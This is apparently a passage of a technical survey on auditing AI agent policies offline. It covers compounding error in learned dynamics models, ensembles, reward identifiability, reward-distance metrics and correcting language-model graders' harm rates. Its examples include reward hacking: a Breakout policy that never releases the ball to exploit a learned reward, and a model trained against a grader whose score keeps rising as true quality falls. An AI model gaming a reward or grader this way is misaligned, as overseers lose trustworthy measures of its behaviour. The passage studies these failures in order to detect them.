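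Gates of this kind already exist in business settings. *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) uses effective sample size to screen pricing policies for an online marketplace. It downgrades a policy whose estimate depends on a few extreme weights, and sends one that passes to an online test rather than directly to launch. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) uses past A/B tests to choose among a fixed set of candidates. This case is favourable because the experimenters randomised the actions and so know the behaviour policy.

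A gate that approves changes based on offline scores can also remove the evidence needed to check it. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) examines companies that release changes to language-model systems this way. Once the gate is in use, only the changes sent to a live experiment produce real outcomes. If high scores stop leading to good results, the remaining data can look the same as before. The proposed remedy is to send a random share of the approved changes to live experiments anyway.

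## How fast do errors grow in a learned dynamics model?

When the logs cover too little of what the target policy would do, an auditor can use rollouts in a learned dynamics model. How far the auditor can trust these rollouts depends on how quickly the model's errors grow.

### One rollout, step by step

Suppose a model predicts a patient's glucose from hour to hour. A rollout starts from a real chart at 200 mg/dL, and the agent gives four units of insulin. The real patient would fall to 160, but the model predicts 170. The agent then gives three units, when it would have given two at 160. The second prediction therefore starts from the wrong glucose level and the wrong dose, and the model adds a new error. After several hours, the simulated patient may have a combination of glucose, recent doses and other features that does not appear in any chart. The model has no data on such patients,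 so its errors are likely to be larger than in any test on real records.

The usual test of a dynamics model starts every prediction from a real recorded state, so it doesn't measure how errors grow over a rollout. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) points out that a model can do well on such one-step tests while its errors over a whole rollout remain uncontrolled.

### The Lipschitz bound

The standard bound on this growth depends on ε, the largest error the model makes in a single step, and the system's Lipschitz constant L. If two states receive the same action, the next two states are at most L times as far apart as the first two. Differences therefore shrink when L is below 1, as they do between two pendulums that friction brings to rest, and can grow when L is above 1, as they do between two pencils balanced on their points.

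Song, Wang and Li (2026), in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, give a full proof. The real system $f$ and the model $\hat f$ start in the same state and receive the same fixed actions. Let $e_k$ be the distance between the predicted state $\hat s_k$ and the true state $s_k$ after $k$ steps. The next error has two parts, the model's new mistake and the old gap after the system has stretched it:

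$$e_{k+1}\le\|\hat f(\hat s_k,a_k)-f(\hat s_k,a_k)\|+\|f(\hat s_k,a_k)-f(s_k,a_k)\|\le\varepsilon+L\,e_k$$

Since $e_0=0$, the error is at most ε after one step, ε + Lε after two, and so on:

$$e_k\le\varepsilon\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}L^i$$

With a one-step error of 0.01, the bound grows as follows:

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
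| 20 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |

With L = 0.9, the bound levels off at 0.1, because old errors shrink as fast as new ones arrive. With L = 1.1, it eventually doubles about every seven steps, so halving the one-step error gains only about seven more steps of rollout. If every state variable runs from 0 to 1, a bound of 11.6 is uninformative. The effect on the estimated value can be worse. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) shows that the error in total reward can grow with the square of the horizon even when state errors only add up.

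Different proofs require the auditor to measure the one-step error, ε, at different states. In the proof by Song and colleagues, L describes the real system, and ε has to hold at the simulated states, where there may be no data. *Predictive but Not Plannable* uses the L of the learned model instead, which an auditor can probe directly. The proof then needs ε to hold only at the states the target policy would visit after deployment, but the logs cover only states the behaviour policy visited. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) uses a similar version and cautions that its constants apply only to the rollouts considered, not to the model as a whole.

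The bound also assumes that the actions are fixed in advance, whereas an agent reacts to what it sees. Suppose a deviation from the target glucose would grow by 10% per step if left alone, so L = 1.1. A policy whose doses remove 0.3 of the deviation at each step lowers the factor to 0.8, so errors shrink. A policy that overcorrects or switches abruptly between doses can raise the factor above 1.1. Whether a dynamics model is accurate enough for an audit can therefore depend on the policy being audited.

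### Why real errors can be smaller, or jump

The bound assumes that every one-step error is as large as possible, that all the errors point in the same direction, and that the system multiplies them by the full factor L at each step. If instead L = 1 and the errors are independent, with an average of zero and a typical size of 0.01, the typical error after 50 steps is about 0.07, compared with a bound of 0.5. A learned model's errors may not cancel this well, because one gap in the data can bias many predictions in the same direction.

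In some systems, the effect of past errors also fades. *SmallWorlds* (2025), which tests world models (learned simulators) in simple isolated environments, found that prediction error fell late in a task with a spinning object, probably because the object came to rest, which a model can predict even if it got the spin wrong.

Contact has the opposite effect. If a simulated gripper closes two millimetres too far to the left, it may miss a cup that the real gripper moves. No finite L describes the system at such a point, because an arbitrarily small difference can produce a large one. Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2024) note in *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* that contact forces often make the dynamics discontinuous in three of their five continuous-control tasks. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) calls L > 1 the norm for chaotic systems and for robots that handle objects.

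Thresholds in human decisions work the same way. If nurses give sugar when glucose drops below 70, a model that predicts 71 when the real value is 69 has made an error of only two points, but the simulated patient doesn't get the sugar that the real patient gets.

Partial observation causes an error that a one-step test may miss. For example, suppose two patients have identical charts, but one is more sensitive to insulin. Each hour, the sensitive patient's glucose falls 2 mg/dL more than average and the other's falls 2 mg/dL less. After ten hours, the sensitive patient is 20 mg/dL below the average and the other is 20 mg/dL above it. A model that adds a random deviation of +2 or −2 mg/dL every hour reproduces the spread of hourly changes exactly, so its hourly predictions look perfect. But its simulated patients typically end up only about 6 mg/dL from the average after ten hours, because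 their deviations partly cancel. An auditor using this model would underestimate the risk of severe lows.

### Measured error growth

Short-term accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy over a long rollout. In *SmallWorlds*, a model called MoSim, which predicts each state only from the one before it, had relatively low error at first, but its error then grew exponentially. The error of three other models grew much less. One explanation *SmallWorlds* offers is that these models gradually lose information about the starting state and rely on the general dynamics they learned. If so, a flat error curve can mean that the model has stopped tracking the particular case.

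Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkyJEPA*, separated accumulated error from ordinary prediction error for a quadrotor, a four-rotor drone. They divided a model's error when it ran on its own predictions by its error when it received the true past states. A ratio of 1 means that reusing its predictions added no error. For a standard model that predicts the drone's state directly, the ratio passed 1 after about 12 steps and reached about 2.4 at step 60, or three seconds of flight. For their own model, which predicts a compressed representation of the state, it reached about 1.4.

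An auditor can compute this ratio from logs by running the model from a recorded state with the recorded actions and comparing the rollout with what happened. This is a much better check than a one-step test, but it covers only the behaviour policy's actions, so a good result doesn't show that the model will stay accurate when the target policy acts differently.

### Ensembles and their disagreement

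An ensemble is a set of models trained on the same data, usually from different random starting weights. Where data are plentiful, the members learn to make similar predictions. Elsewhere, they extrapolate differently, so disagreement is a sign that their predictions may be wrong. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) showed this with two slot-machine arms, only one of which was covered by the data. The ensemble's disagreement was about ten times larger for the unseen arm. In a simulated running task, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the error accumulated over a rollout.

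Ensembles help an auditor see where predictions are unreliable and how much the estimated risk depends on the choice of model, though they do not make the individual predictions more accurate. For this purpose, each rollout should use one member from start to finish, as Ni and colleagues do. Differences between members' average results then reflect parametric uncertainty, while variation among one member's rollouts reflects chance. Many earlier methods pick a new member at random for every step, which mixes the two and lets the members' errors partly cancel.

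Ensemble size matters most for rare harms. In the earlier overdose example, one in ten plausible models predicts a high rate of severe harm. If the ensemble's members are like independent draws from the plausible models, an ensemble of five has a 59% chance of containing no such model, while an ensemble of 100 has a chance of about 1 in 40,000. Ni and colleagues found that reducing their ensemble from 100 members to five lowered the average score of the trained policies from 80.1 to 65.9 on 12 simulated locomotion datasets. These scores don't measure how well the ensemble predicts a policy's value.

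Members can also agree and all be wrong, because they share the same data, the same inputs and often the same network design. In the earlier example of hidden frailty, every member would learn the recorded harm rate of 2.6% instead of the true 5%. The same can happen if a hospital changes its equipment after the records end, or if the records contain no failures. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, warns that safety-critical failures and rare faults may never appear in a fixed training set. Disagreement measures only the uncertainty that these models can express, so low disagreement is weak evidence of safety when the records are confounded or lack failures.

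### How long should a rollout be?

The older advice is to keep rollouts short. The model starts from a real logged state, runs for $h$ steps, and leaves the rest of the episode to a learned value function $\hat Q$:

$$\hat V_h=\sum_{j=0}^{h-1}\gamma^j\hat r_j+\gamma^h\hat Q(\hat s_h,\pi(\hat s_h))$$

A short rollout gives dynamics errors little time to grow, but it relies heavily on $\hat Q$, which has the same problem with missing data as fitted Q-evaluation. With γ = 0.99, the weight on $\hat Q$ is 0.95 after five steps and 0.13 after 200. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes this dilemma, in which errors accumulate in the value function when rollouts are short and in the dynamics when they are long.

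To measure the benefit of longer rollouts without dynamics error, Palenicek and colleagues replaced the learned model with the simulator itself. When they used the rollouts to train a value function, extending them beyond five steps helped little in most cases. This is a good reason not to spend computing time on long rollouts during training. The finding doesn't apply to audits, because an auditor with a perfect simulator could run whole episodes and estimate the policy's value to any desired precision.

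Ni and colleagues argue for long rollouts even with learned models. Most methods that train policies from logs are explicitly conservative, penalising actions missing from the data or limiting rollouts to a few steps. Their method, NEUBAY (first released in December 2025), does neither. It trains a policy to do well on average across an ensemble of 100 models and stops a rollout only when the members disagree more than they do anywhere in the training data. On 21 of 23 tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, the longest quarter of rollouts each lasted at least a minimum number of steps that ranged from 64 to 512 across tasks.

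Stopping rollouts earlier made the results much worse. On the 12 locomotion datasets, the average score was 80.1 with the most permissive cut-off. It fell to 45.1 when Ni and colleagues set the cut-off at the 99th percentile of disagreement in the data, and to 22.5 at the 90th. In the failed runs, the value function predicted far higher returns than the policies achieved. Long rollouts reduced this overestimation by replacing more of the value function's estimate with rewards predicted step by step.

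The method also uses layer normalisation, which rescales the network's internal features to a fixed size at every step. This limits how far one prediction can move the state, so the simulated state drifts at most in proportion to the number of steps. Without it, predictions in the running task diverged after around ten steps. Layer normalisation keeps predictions within a plausible range, but they can still be wrong.

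The evidence supports long rollouts under certain conditions. NEUBAY had the best average score on seven of 33 datasets, with a statistically significant lead on three. On average, it trailed the best competing method in all four groups of tasks, narrowly in one (80.1 against 83.6) and badly in maze navigation (28.8 against 64.9 for the best model-based method). It was among the best methods on only three of 15 datasets with narrow coverage. Ni and colleagues suggest bringing back uncertainty penalties for safety-critical uses.

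The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the older warning mainly concerns rollouts of a fixed length, and NEUBAY stops a rollout when its models' predictions differ too much. But Ni and colleagues measured policy training, not auditing, and they chose two settings for each dataset by running the trained policies in the true environment, which an auditor can't do before deployment. Their rollouts also started from states throughout the logs, while an audit has to simulate whole episodes from the beginning.

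*Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) comes closer to testing evaluation. It computed reference values for 256 state-action pairs by running the policy 2,048 times from each pair in the simulator that served as the real environment. Value estimates were more accurate when the value function was trained on rollouts from the learned model as well as on recorded data, especially early in training. The estimates used only five model steps, so this result doesn't show that rollouts of several hundred steps are accurate.

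Dropping the rollouts that an adaptive cut-off stops would bias an audit's estimate of harm, because those rollouts have entered unfamiliar states, where harm may be most likely. As with the earlier bounds for missing coverage, it is safer to calculate the harm rate twice, assuming first that none of the stopped rollouts would end in harm and then that all of them would. If 1% of all rollouts finish and end in harm, and the cut-off stops another 5%, the simulated harm rate is between 1% and 6%. Errors in the finished rollouts could still put the true rate outside that range.

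### Predicting several steps at once

Another remedy is to predict the state many steps ahead directly from the starting state and the sequence of actions. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, for example, uses a diffusion model, the kind of network used in many image generators, to produce a whole sequence of future states. No intermediate prediction becomes an input, so the sum of powers of L disappears. But *Beyond Myopic World Models* stresses that the combined effect of 50 actions is harder to learn than the effect of one. Direct prediction is better only if its error at the final step is smaller than the accumulated error of the step-by-step model.

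Song and colleagues found that models predicting short chunks of steps had consistently lower error than a one-step model run repeatedly. Policies trained with these models did best with chunks of two or four steps, and worse with five. Chunks also create a problem for auditing, because a model that needs all the actions in advance cannot simulate a policy that chooses each action after seeing the latest state.

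*ADM-V2* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that avoids this problem. The model encodes the starting state once, then takes in one action at a time and updates an internal memory. At each step it decodes a predicted state, which the policy uses to choose the next action, but the model restarts from a predicted state only at the end of a window. With eight-step windows, a 1,000-step episode has 124 restarts, while a one-step model feeds its own prediction back in 999 times. Errors can still enter through the actions, since the policy chooses them based on predicted states.

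This work is relevant to audits because Lin and colleagues used full-length rollouts to evaluate policies as well as to train them. On DOPE, a benchmark for off-policy evaluation, they report more accurate estimates than other methods. They also proved a bound on the error in a policy's estimated value. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and windows of eight steps, this bound is tighter than the one for a one-step model as long as the largest error within a window is less than about 7.7 times the one-step error. Another part of the bound grows with the difference between the target and behaviour policies, and longer windows do not reduce that part.

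The model also estimates its uncertainty by predicting the same state from several earlier starting points and measuring how much the predictions differ. This takes less compute than training an ensemble of networks, but the predictions all come from one network, so they can be wrong in the same way.

### Latent states and built-in physics

A latent-state model compresses each observation into a shorter list of numbers and predicts how that list changes. It can ignore details such as sensor noise that would otherwise add error at every step. Rao and colleagues found that their latent rollouts also followed smoother paths. The latent model scored about 0.75 and the direct model about −0.4 on a scale where 1 means that every step continues in the same direction and negative values mean that the path doubles back. With no added sensor noise, the latent model's median error was about 55% lower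 than the direct model's, but at the highest noise level it was only about 10% lower.

Compression helps an audit only if the latent state keeps the information needed to predict harm. A model that discards a faint early sign of a failing motor could predict its latent state very accurately and still miss the resulting crash. An auditor therefore has to translate the predictions back into physical quantities and check those.

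In Rao and colleagues' offline tests, this translation made the largest difference. The direct model's predicted position was off by 8.80 metres on average, and adding a training penalty for violating physics reduced this to 7.12. The latent model with an ordinary neural network as translator was off by 5.56 metres. Replacing that translator with one built around the equations of motion, so that the network had to learn only corrections, cut the error to 1.43 metres. The error in the drone's orientation fell from 40.2 to 4.7 degrees. This translator depends on known equations, and few settings outside robotics have equations this reliable.

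The model also worked in real outdoor flights, although Rao and colleagues had trained it only in simulation. Across five flight paths, the drone's average position error was between 0.24 and 0.45 metres, compared with 0.39 to 0.61 for a controller using the direct model. But the controller looked only 15 steps (0.75 seconds) ahead, carried out the first action and then planned again from fresh sensor readings. A rollout in an audit has no fresh readings to correct it, so a dynamics model that is good enough for flying a drone may still be too inaccurate to predict how often the drone will crash.

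## How wrong can a learned reward be?

An auditor also needs a reward to turn a dynamics model's predictions into a value or a harm rate. If nobody can write the reward as a formula, it has to be learned from data, usually one of four kinds.

Preference comparisons come from people who look at two runs, or two clips, and pick the better one. The usual model (Bradley–Terry) assumes that their choices depend on the difference between the two returns, $G_1$ and $G_2$:

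$$P(\text{run 2 preferred})=\frac{e^{\beta G_2}}{e^{\beta G_1}+e^{\beta G_2}}$$

Here β describes how consistent the rater is. The learner looks for a reward function that makes the recorded choices probable.

A learner given expert demonstrations looks for a reward under which the expert's behaviour would be close to optimal. This requires an assumption about how well the expert chooses. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that human demonstrations rarely fit the standard assumptions perfectly.

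A proxy outcome is a measurement used in place of the outcome people care about. GLUCOSE's reward, for example, includes blood sugar but not infections or kidney injury, and more data would not fix that omission.

A grader model, now often a language model, reads the record of a run and labels the run successful, failed or harmful.

### Several rewards fit the same data

Even unlimited data can leave the reward undetermined. One reason is potential shaping, which gives each state a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a long run, the intermediate terms cancel and the return changes by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. If all starting states have the same Φ, this change is the same for every complete run, so comparisons between complete runs and the ranking of policies stay the same, but every policy's value shifts. The scale of the reward is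 also unknown unless the auditor knows β. An auditor can use a reward learned from such comparisons to shortlist policies, but cannot use it to show that a policy meets an absolute standard unless some outcomes have a known value.

Even the ranking can be wrong when runs vary in length. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step until it finishes a task. Adding 2 points to every step doesn't change how two clips of equal length compare, because both gain the same total. But the agent scores highest by finishing quickly under the original reward, and by never finishing under the new one. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that the standard preference model cannot distinguish two such rewards.

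Two rewards can match on the labelled states but differ on states that only the target policy reaches, which is the most serious problem for an audit. Suppose one reward is −1 whenever glucose is below 70 mg/dL, and another is identical down to 60 but falls to −10 at 30. If the labelled charts never go below 60, both fit equally well. A target policy that leaves patients at 30 for 1% of the time scores 0.09 per hour lower under the second reward. Reddy and colleagues make the same point with the trolley problem, in which a driver can divert a train from one group of people towards another. Two moral views give the same answer when one track is empty, so labels from such cases do not reveal which view the rater holds. The labels have to include the rare case in which diverting the train would save more people but kill someone.

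Demonstrations are also ambiguous because an expert's choices depend only on the average reward of each action. Suppose a dose causes low blood sugar in 10% of patients. A reward of −1 for low blood sugar and 0 otherwise averages −0.1, and so does a reward of −0.1 whatever happens. If the dose causes low blood sugar in 50% of patients at a new hospital, the first reward averages −0.5 and the second still averages −0.1. Skalse and colleagues proved that, because of this ambiguity, the learned reward can be essentially arbitrary wherever the new environment's dynamics differ from the old. Comparisons of short recorded clips can avoid the problem, since the rater sees what happened after each action.

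*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses the term "feasible set" for the rewards that are equally plausible given the data. An auditor could report the target policy's lowest and highest values across the rewards in this set. The range may be very wide if the policy visits states that nobody labelled.

### Reward models outside their training data

A training method returns one of the rewards that fit the training data, and its design affects which one. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compared two kinds of reward model trained on the same preferences, starting from the same language model. One outputs a score directly, and the other calculates the score from the probabilities the language model gives to the words of a response. On mathematics problems outside the training data, the first picked the better answer 98.8%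 of the time and the second 51.5%, which is close to guessing.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models, mostly on questions from real users that earlier benchmarks had not used. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The new format probably explains part of the drop, because models had to pick the best of four answers instead of two, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. The top model scored 84.1% overall, ranging from 66.3% on following precise instructions to 98.4% on staying on topic. In the paper's training experiments, a high-scoring reward model could also give much worse results if it and the policy came from different families of language models. A good benchmark score therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy on a particular agent's behaviour.

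Errors tend to grow when an agent trains against the reward, because training favours behaviour that the reward overrates. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) followed a language model trained on medical questions with a grader that applied written criteria. On a different, harder set of questions, the grader's score and a separate "gold" score, which stood in for true quality, rose together for about 240 training steps. The gold score peaked at 31.2% and was lower by step 600, while the grader's score kept rising to 72%. An auditor who used the training grader would have picked the later, worse version. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends independent tests and tracking outputs that get an unusually high reward but do poorly on other checks.

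*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a correction that needs no new labels. It retrains the reward model with importance weights that emphasize comparisons between responses the new policy is likely to produce. As in off-policy evaluation, these weights are unreliable if the old policy almost never produced those responses.

### Scoring a policy under many possible rewards

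Bayesian reward learning keeps the whole range of plausible rewards. It starts with a prior distribution over reward functions and gives more weight to those under which the recorded preferences $D$ are more probable:

$$P(R\mid D)\propto P(D\mid R)\,P(R)$$

The result is called the posterior. The auditor draws many rewards from it and calculates the target policy's value under each. The 5% value at risk is the 5th percentile of these values. If the model's assumptions hold, the true value is above this percentile with 95% probability. Unlike the CVaR described earlier, which measures the worst runs, this percentile reflects uncertainty about the reward. A policy can have a good 5th percentile and still cause rare disasters, because its value under each sampled reward is an average over all runs.

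Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, made it practical to evaluate a video game policy under many possible rewards. Their network reduces each screen to 65 features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. After running a policy to find its average feature totals, they could calculate its value under any set of weights with one dot product. Sampling 100,000 sets of weights took about five minutes on a laptop.

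Brown and Niekum's best-known test used Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball to break bricks. The preferences came from 12 demonstrations, the best of which scored 32 points. To see whether a policy could exploit the learned reward, they wrote one that never releases the ball and ran it until the game timed out.

| Policy | Steps | Mean value over posterior | 5th percentile | True score |
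|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely trained | 214 | 0.8 | −1.7 | 2.2 |
| Partly trained | 1,070 | 21.5 | 11.6 | 43.8 |
| Trained on the average reward | 3,250 | 88.1 | 25.2 | 392.5 |
| Trained on the most probable reward | 29,761 | 2,030.4 | 75.7 | 419.7 |
| Never releases the ball | 99,994 | 6,256.2 | −134.9 | 0 |

Better players usually last longer, so a small reward for every step can fit the preferences well. The idle policy's reward averaged only 0.06 per step, but over almost 100,000 steps this gave it by far the highest mean. Under some plausible rewards, each idle step had a reward slightly below −0.001, which adds up to the −134.9 at the 5th percentile. Ranking by the 5th percentile put all seven policies in the experiment in the right order, including two not in the table.

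The evidence is limited. In some of the other four games, the posterior was less useful for ranking policies, perhaps because the features fitted the training rankings too closely. The preferences came from true game scores and the policies ran in the actual game, so the tests did not cover errors in human preferences or in a learned dynamics model. The method varies only the weights on fixed features. If no feature measures a harm, that harm affects none of the sampled rewards, so the 5th percentile does not reflect it.

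According to the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), researchers often use ensembles to estimate the uncertainty of language-model rewards. The members of these ensembles can share an error, as they can in ensembles of dynamics models. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* derives a way to train a policy for the worst case when the true reward is uncertain. It also derives a rule for stopping training before further optimisation of an imperfect reward does damage.

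### Comparing rewards without training an agent

A common test of a learned reward is to train an agent on it and see whether the agent behaves well. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, explain how this test can mislead. Suppose people prefer outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent correctly goes to A in testing. If A is unavailable after deployment, it goes to C, the worst outcome.

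Their alternative, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), measures the distance between two reward functions directly. It first removes any potential shaping from each:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The states $S$ and $S'$ and the action $A$ are independent random draws. EPIC then finds the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a set of transitions and converts it into a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The distance is 0 if the rewards differ only in shaping and positive scale, and 1 if they are exact opposites.

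A small distance limits the regret, here the true value lost by optimising one reward instead of the other, to at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}$$

$K$ is large if the optimal policies often make transitions that are rare in the comparison data. With γ = 0.99, $K$ = 10 and a reward of norm 1, a distance of 0.01 means a correlation of 0.9998, yet the bound is 160. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, no two returns can differ by more than 200, so the bound rules out very little.

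EPIC also evaluates rewards on impossible transitions, because it pairs states at random. A learned reward's training data doesn't include a robot teleporting across a room, so its output for that transition may be meaningless. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which draws the next states from a transition model. In a simulated robot-arm task, EPIC rated a reward learned from preferences as slightly closer to the true reward than one fitted to numerical scores (0.165 against 0.182). But agents trained on the preference reward scored 32.8, while those trained on the other scored 82.3. DARD rated the preference reward as farther from the true one (0.064 against 0.050), consistent with the agents' scores.

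DARD depends on the accuracy of the transition model and assumes that the dynamics will stay similar after deployment. DARD uses only short predictions, so errors do not build up over long rollouts. But when Wulfe and colleagues used a learned transition model and data from an expert policy in the robot-arm task, prediction errors made the learned rewards look closer to the true reward than they were. DARD also works poorly when nearby transitions all have similar rewards, as they do for a robot that moves a tiny distance at each step.

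*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of distances that has stronger guarantees and also removes the ambiguity about rewards for different next states. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. In the robot-arm environment, however, sampling noise led to an estimated distance of about 0.9 between two equivalent rewards, whose true distance was 0. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) object in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that calculating STARC distances can take about as much computation as training a policy. They also found that EPIC and DARD are highly sensitive to transitions missing from the sample, and designed an alternative for sparse data.

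An auditor rarely has the true reward to compare with. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models built from different data or by different methods, since agreement makes them more likely to be right. But an average over transitions can give little weight to a rare harm. Suppose ordinary rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and a harm that occurs in one transition in 1,000 lowers the reward by an extra 5 points. Leaving shaping aside, a learned reward that ignores the harm is only 0.08 from the true one. That is within the range of DARD distances, about 0.03 to 0.11, that Wulfe and colleagues found for ordinary learned rewards using data from random actions.

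### Correcting a grader's harm rate

When a grader gives a yes-or-no label, its errors are easier to calculate. Suppose an agent causes harm in 1 of every 1,000 runs. The grader detects 90% of harmful runs (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). In 100,000 runs, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful runs and about 500 of the 99,900 harmless ones. It therefore flags 0.59% of all runs, about six times the true harm rate.

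If $\hat p$ is the flagged share, $\hat q$ the estimated sensitivity and $\hat f$ the estimated false-positive rate, the corrected harm rate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p-\hat f}{\hat q-\hat f}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for language-model graders. In the example, it gives (0.005895 − 0.005)/(0.9 − 0.005) = 0.001, which is correct. But the result depends heavily on the estimated false-positive rate. The table shows the results an auditor would get by using 0.5% when the real rate is slightly different.

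| Real false-positive rate | Share of runs flagged | Corrected harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.49% | −0.01% |
| 0.5% | 0.59% | 0.10% |
| 0.6% | 0.69% | 0.21% |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false-positive rate can double the estimated harm or make it disappear. To estimate that rate to within this margin with 95% confidence, the auditor would need people to label about 19,000 harmless runs. Errors in sensitivity matter less here. If the auditor assumed the grader detected 90% of harmful runs when it actually detected 80%, the corrected rate would be 0.089% instead of 0.1%.

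Calibration sets are often much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this correction when GPT-5.4 judged whether 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. The calibration set had 164 pairs, of which 94 were not similar, and GPT-5.4 got three of those 94 wrong. With only three errors, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. That range may be acceptable when measuring something common, but it is far too wide for measuring a harm that occurs once in 1,000 runs.

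The correction also assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates on the new agent as on the calibration data. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this with two language models that answered biology exam questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. But with one calibration shared between the models, the corrected estimates from two graders put Gemma 33 and 22 points behind, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. The graders were much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. In mathematics, the graders were not clearly better at judging one model than the other, but the shared correction still found a significant difference where there was almost none.

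A safer method, PPI++, uses human labels for the same agent that the auditor is evaluating:

$$\hat\theta=\bar Y_{\mathrm{cal}}+\lambda(\hat p_{\mathrm{test}}-\hat p_{\mathrm{cal}})$$

The estimate starts with the human-labelled average, $\bar Y_{\mathrm{cal}}$, and adds λ times the difference between the grader's averages on the full set and the labelled set. If the grader is poor, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies on the human labels. In Fiedler's biology test, this method got the direction right but overestimated Gemma's lead at 13 to 15 points. It is also of limited help with rare harms, since 1,000 labelled runs would contain only one harmful run on average.

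For rare harms, it makes more sense for people to review every run the grader flags. In the example, they would review about 590 of the 100,000 runs and confirm 90 harms. Dividing 90 by the grader's 90% sensitivity gives the correct total of 100, and the false-positive rate no longer matters. The auditor still has to know the sensitivity, and checking unflagged runs at random is a poor way to estimate it. The grader missed only ten harmful runs, so a random sample of 1,000 unflagged runs would have only about a 10% chance of including any of them. The auditor can instead test the grader on harmful runs created for the purpose, but this will overestimate the sensitivity if those runs are easier to recognise than the harms the agent would cause.

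## How do reward and dynamics errors combine?

In a simulated audit, errors in the learned reward and in the dynamics model both affect a policy's estimated value. An exact formula, the simulation identity, separates the two contributions.

### The simulation identity

Suppose an agent in state $s$ takes an action. The real environment gives reward $r$ and moves to state $s'$, while the learned models predict reward $\hat r$ and next state $\hat s'$. Let $V(s)$ be the policy's true value from state $s$, and $\hat V(s)$ the value that the auditor calculates from the learned models. Each equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

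$$V(s)=\mathbb{E}[r+\gamma V(s')],\qquad \hat V(s)=\mathbb{E}[\hat r+\gamma\hat V(\hat s')]$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first, then adding and subtracting $\gamma\hat V(s')$, gives

$$V(s)-\hat V(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[r-\hat r+\gamma\big(\hat V(s')-\hat V(\hat s')\big)\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')-\hat V(s')\big]$$

The last term is the same gap one real step later. Expanding it again and again leaves a discounted sum of the first bracket along the path that the agent really takes. The discounts 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), so

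$$V(\pi)-\hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\Big[\underbrace{r-\hat r}_{\text{reward error}}+\gamma\underbrace{\big(\hat V(s')-\hat V(\hat s')\big)}_{\text{dynamics error}}\Big]$$

Here $d^\pi$ weights each state and action by the discounted share of time the policy spends there in the real environment. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, give a short matrix proof and treat the identity as a standard result.

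A dynamics error matters only to the extent that it changes $\hat V$. If a model of a patient gets the heart rate wrong but $\hat V$ doesn't depend on heart rate, the error has no effect. Reward errors appear directly in the first term and also change $\hat V$, which weights the dynamics errors. Suppose a learned reward leaves out an injury that doesn't affect what happens next. $\hat V$ is then the same whether or not the injury occurs, so predicting the injury better would not improve the audit.

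The average is over states that the target policy visits in reality, which the auditor can't observe before deployment. Swapping the roles of the real and learned models gives a version that averages over simulated states but requires the true value function. An auditor therefore has to bound the error or estimate its likely size.

### The worst case

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, so no policy's value can exceed 100. If the learned reward is off by at most 0.01 everywhere, the first term of the identity changes the value by at most 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1.

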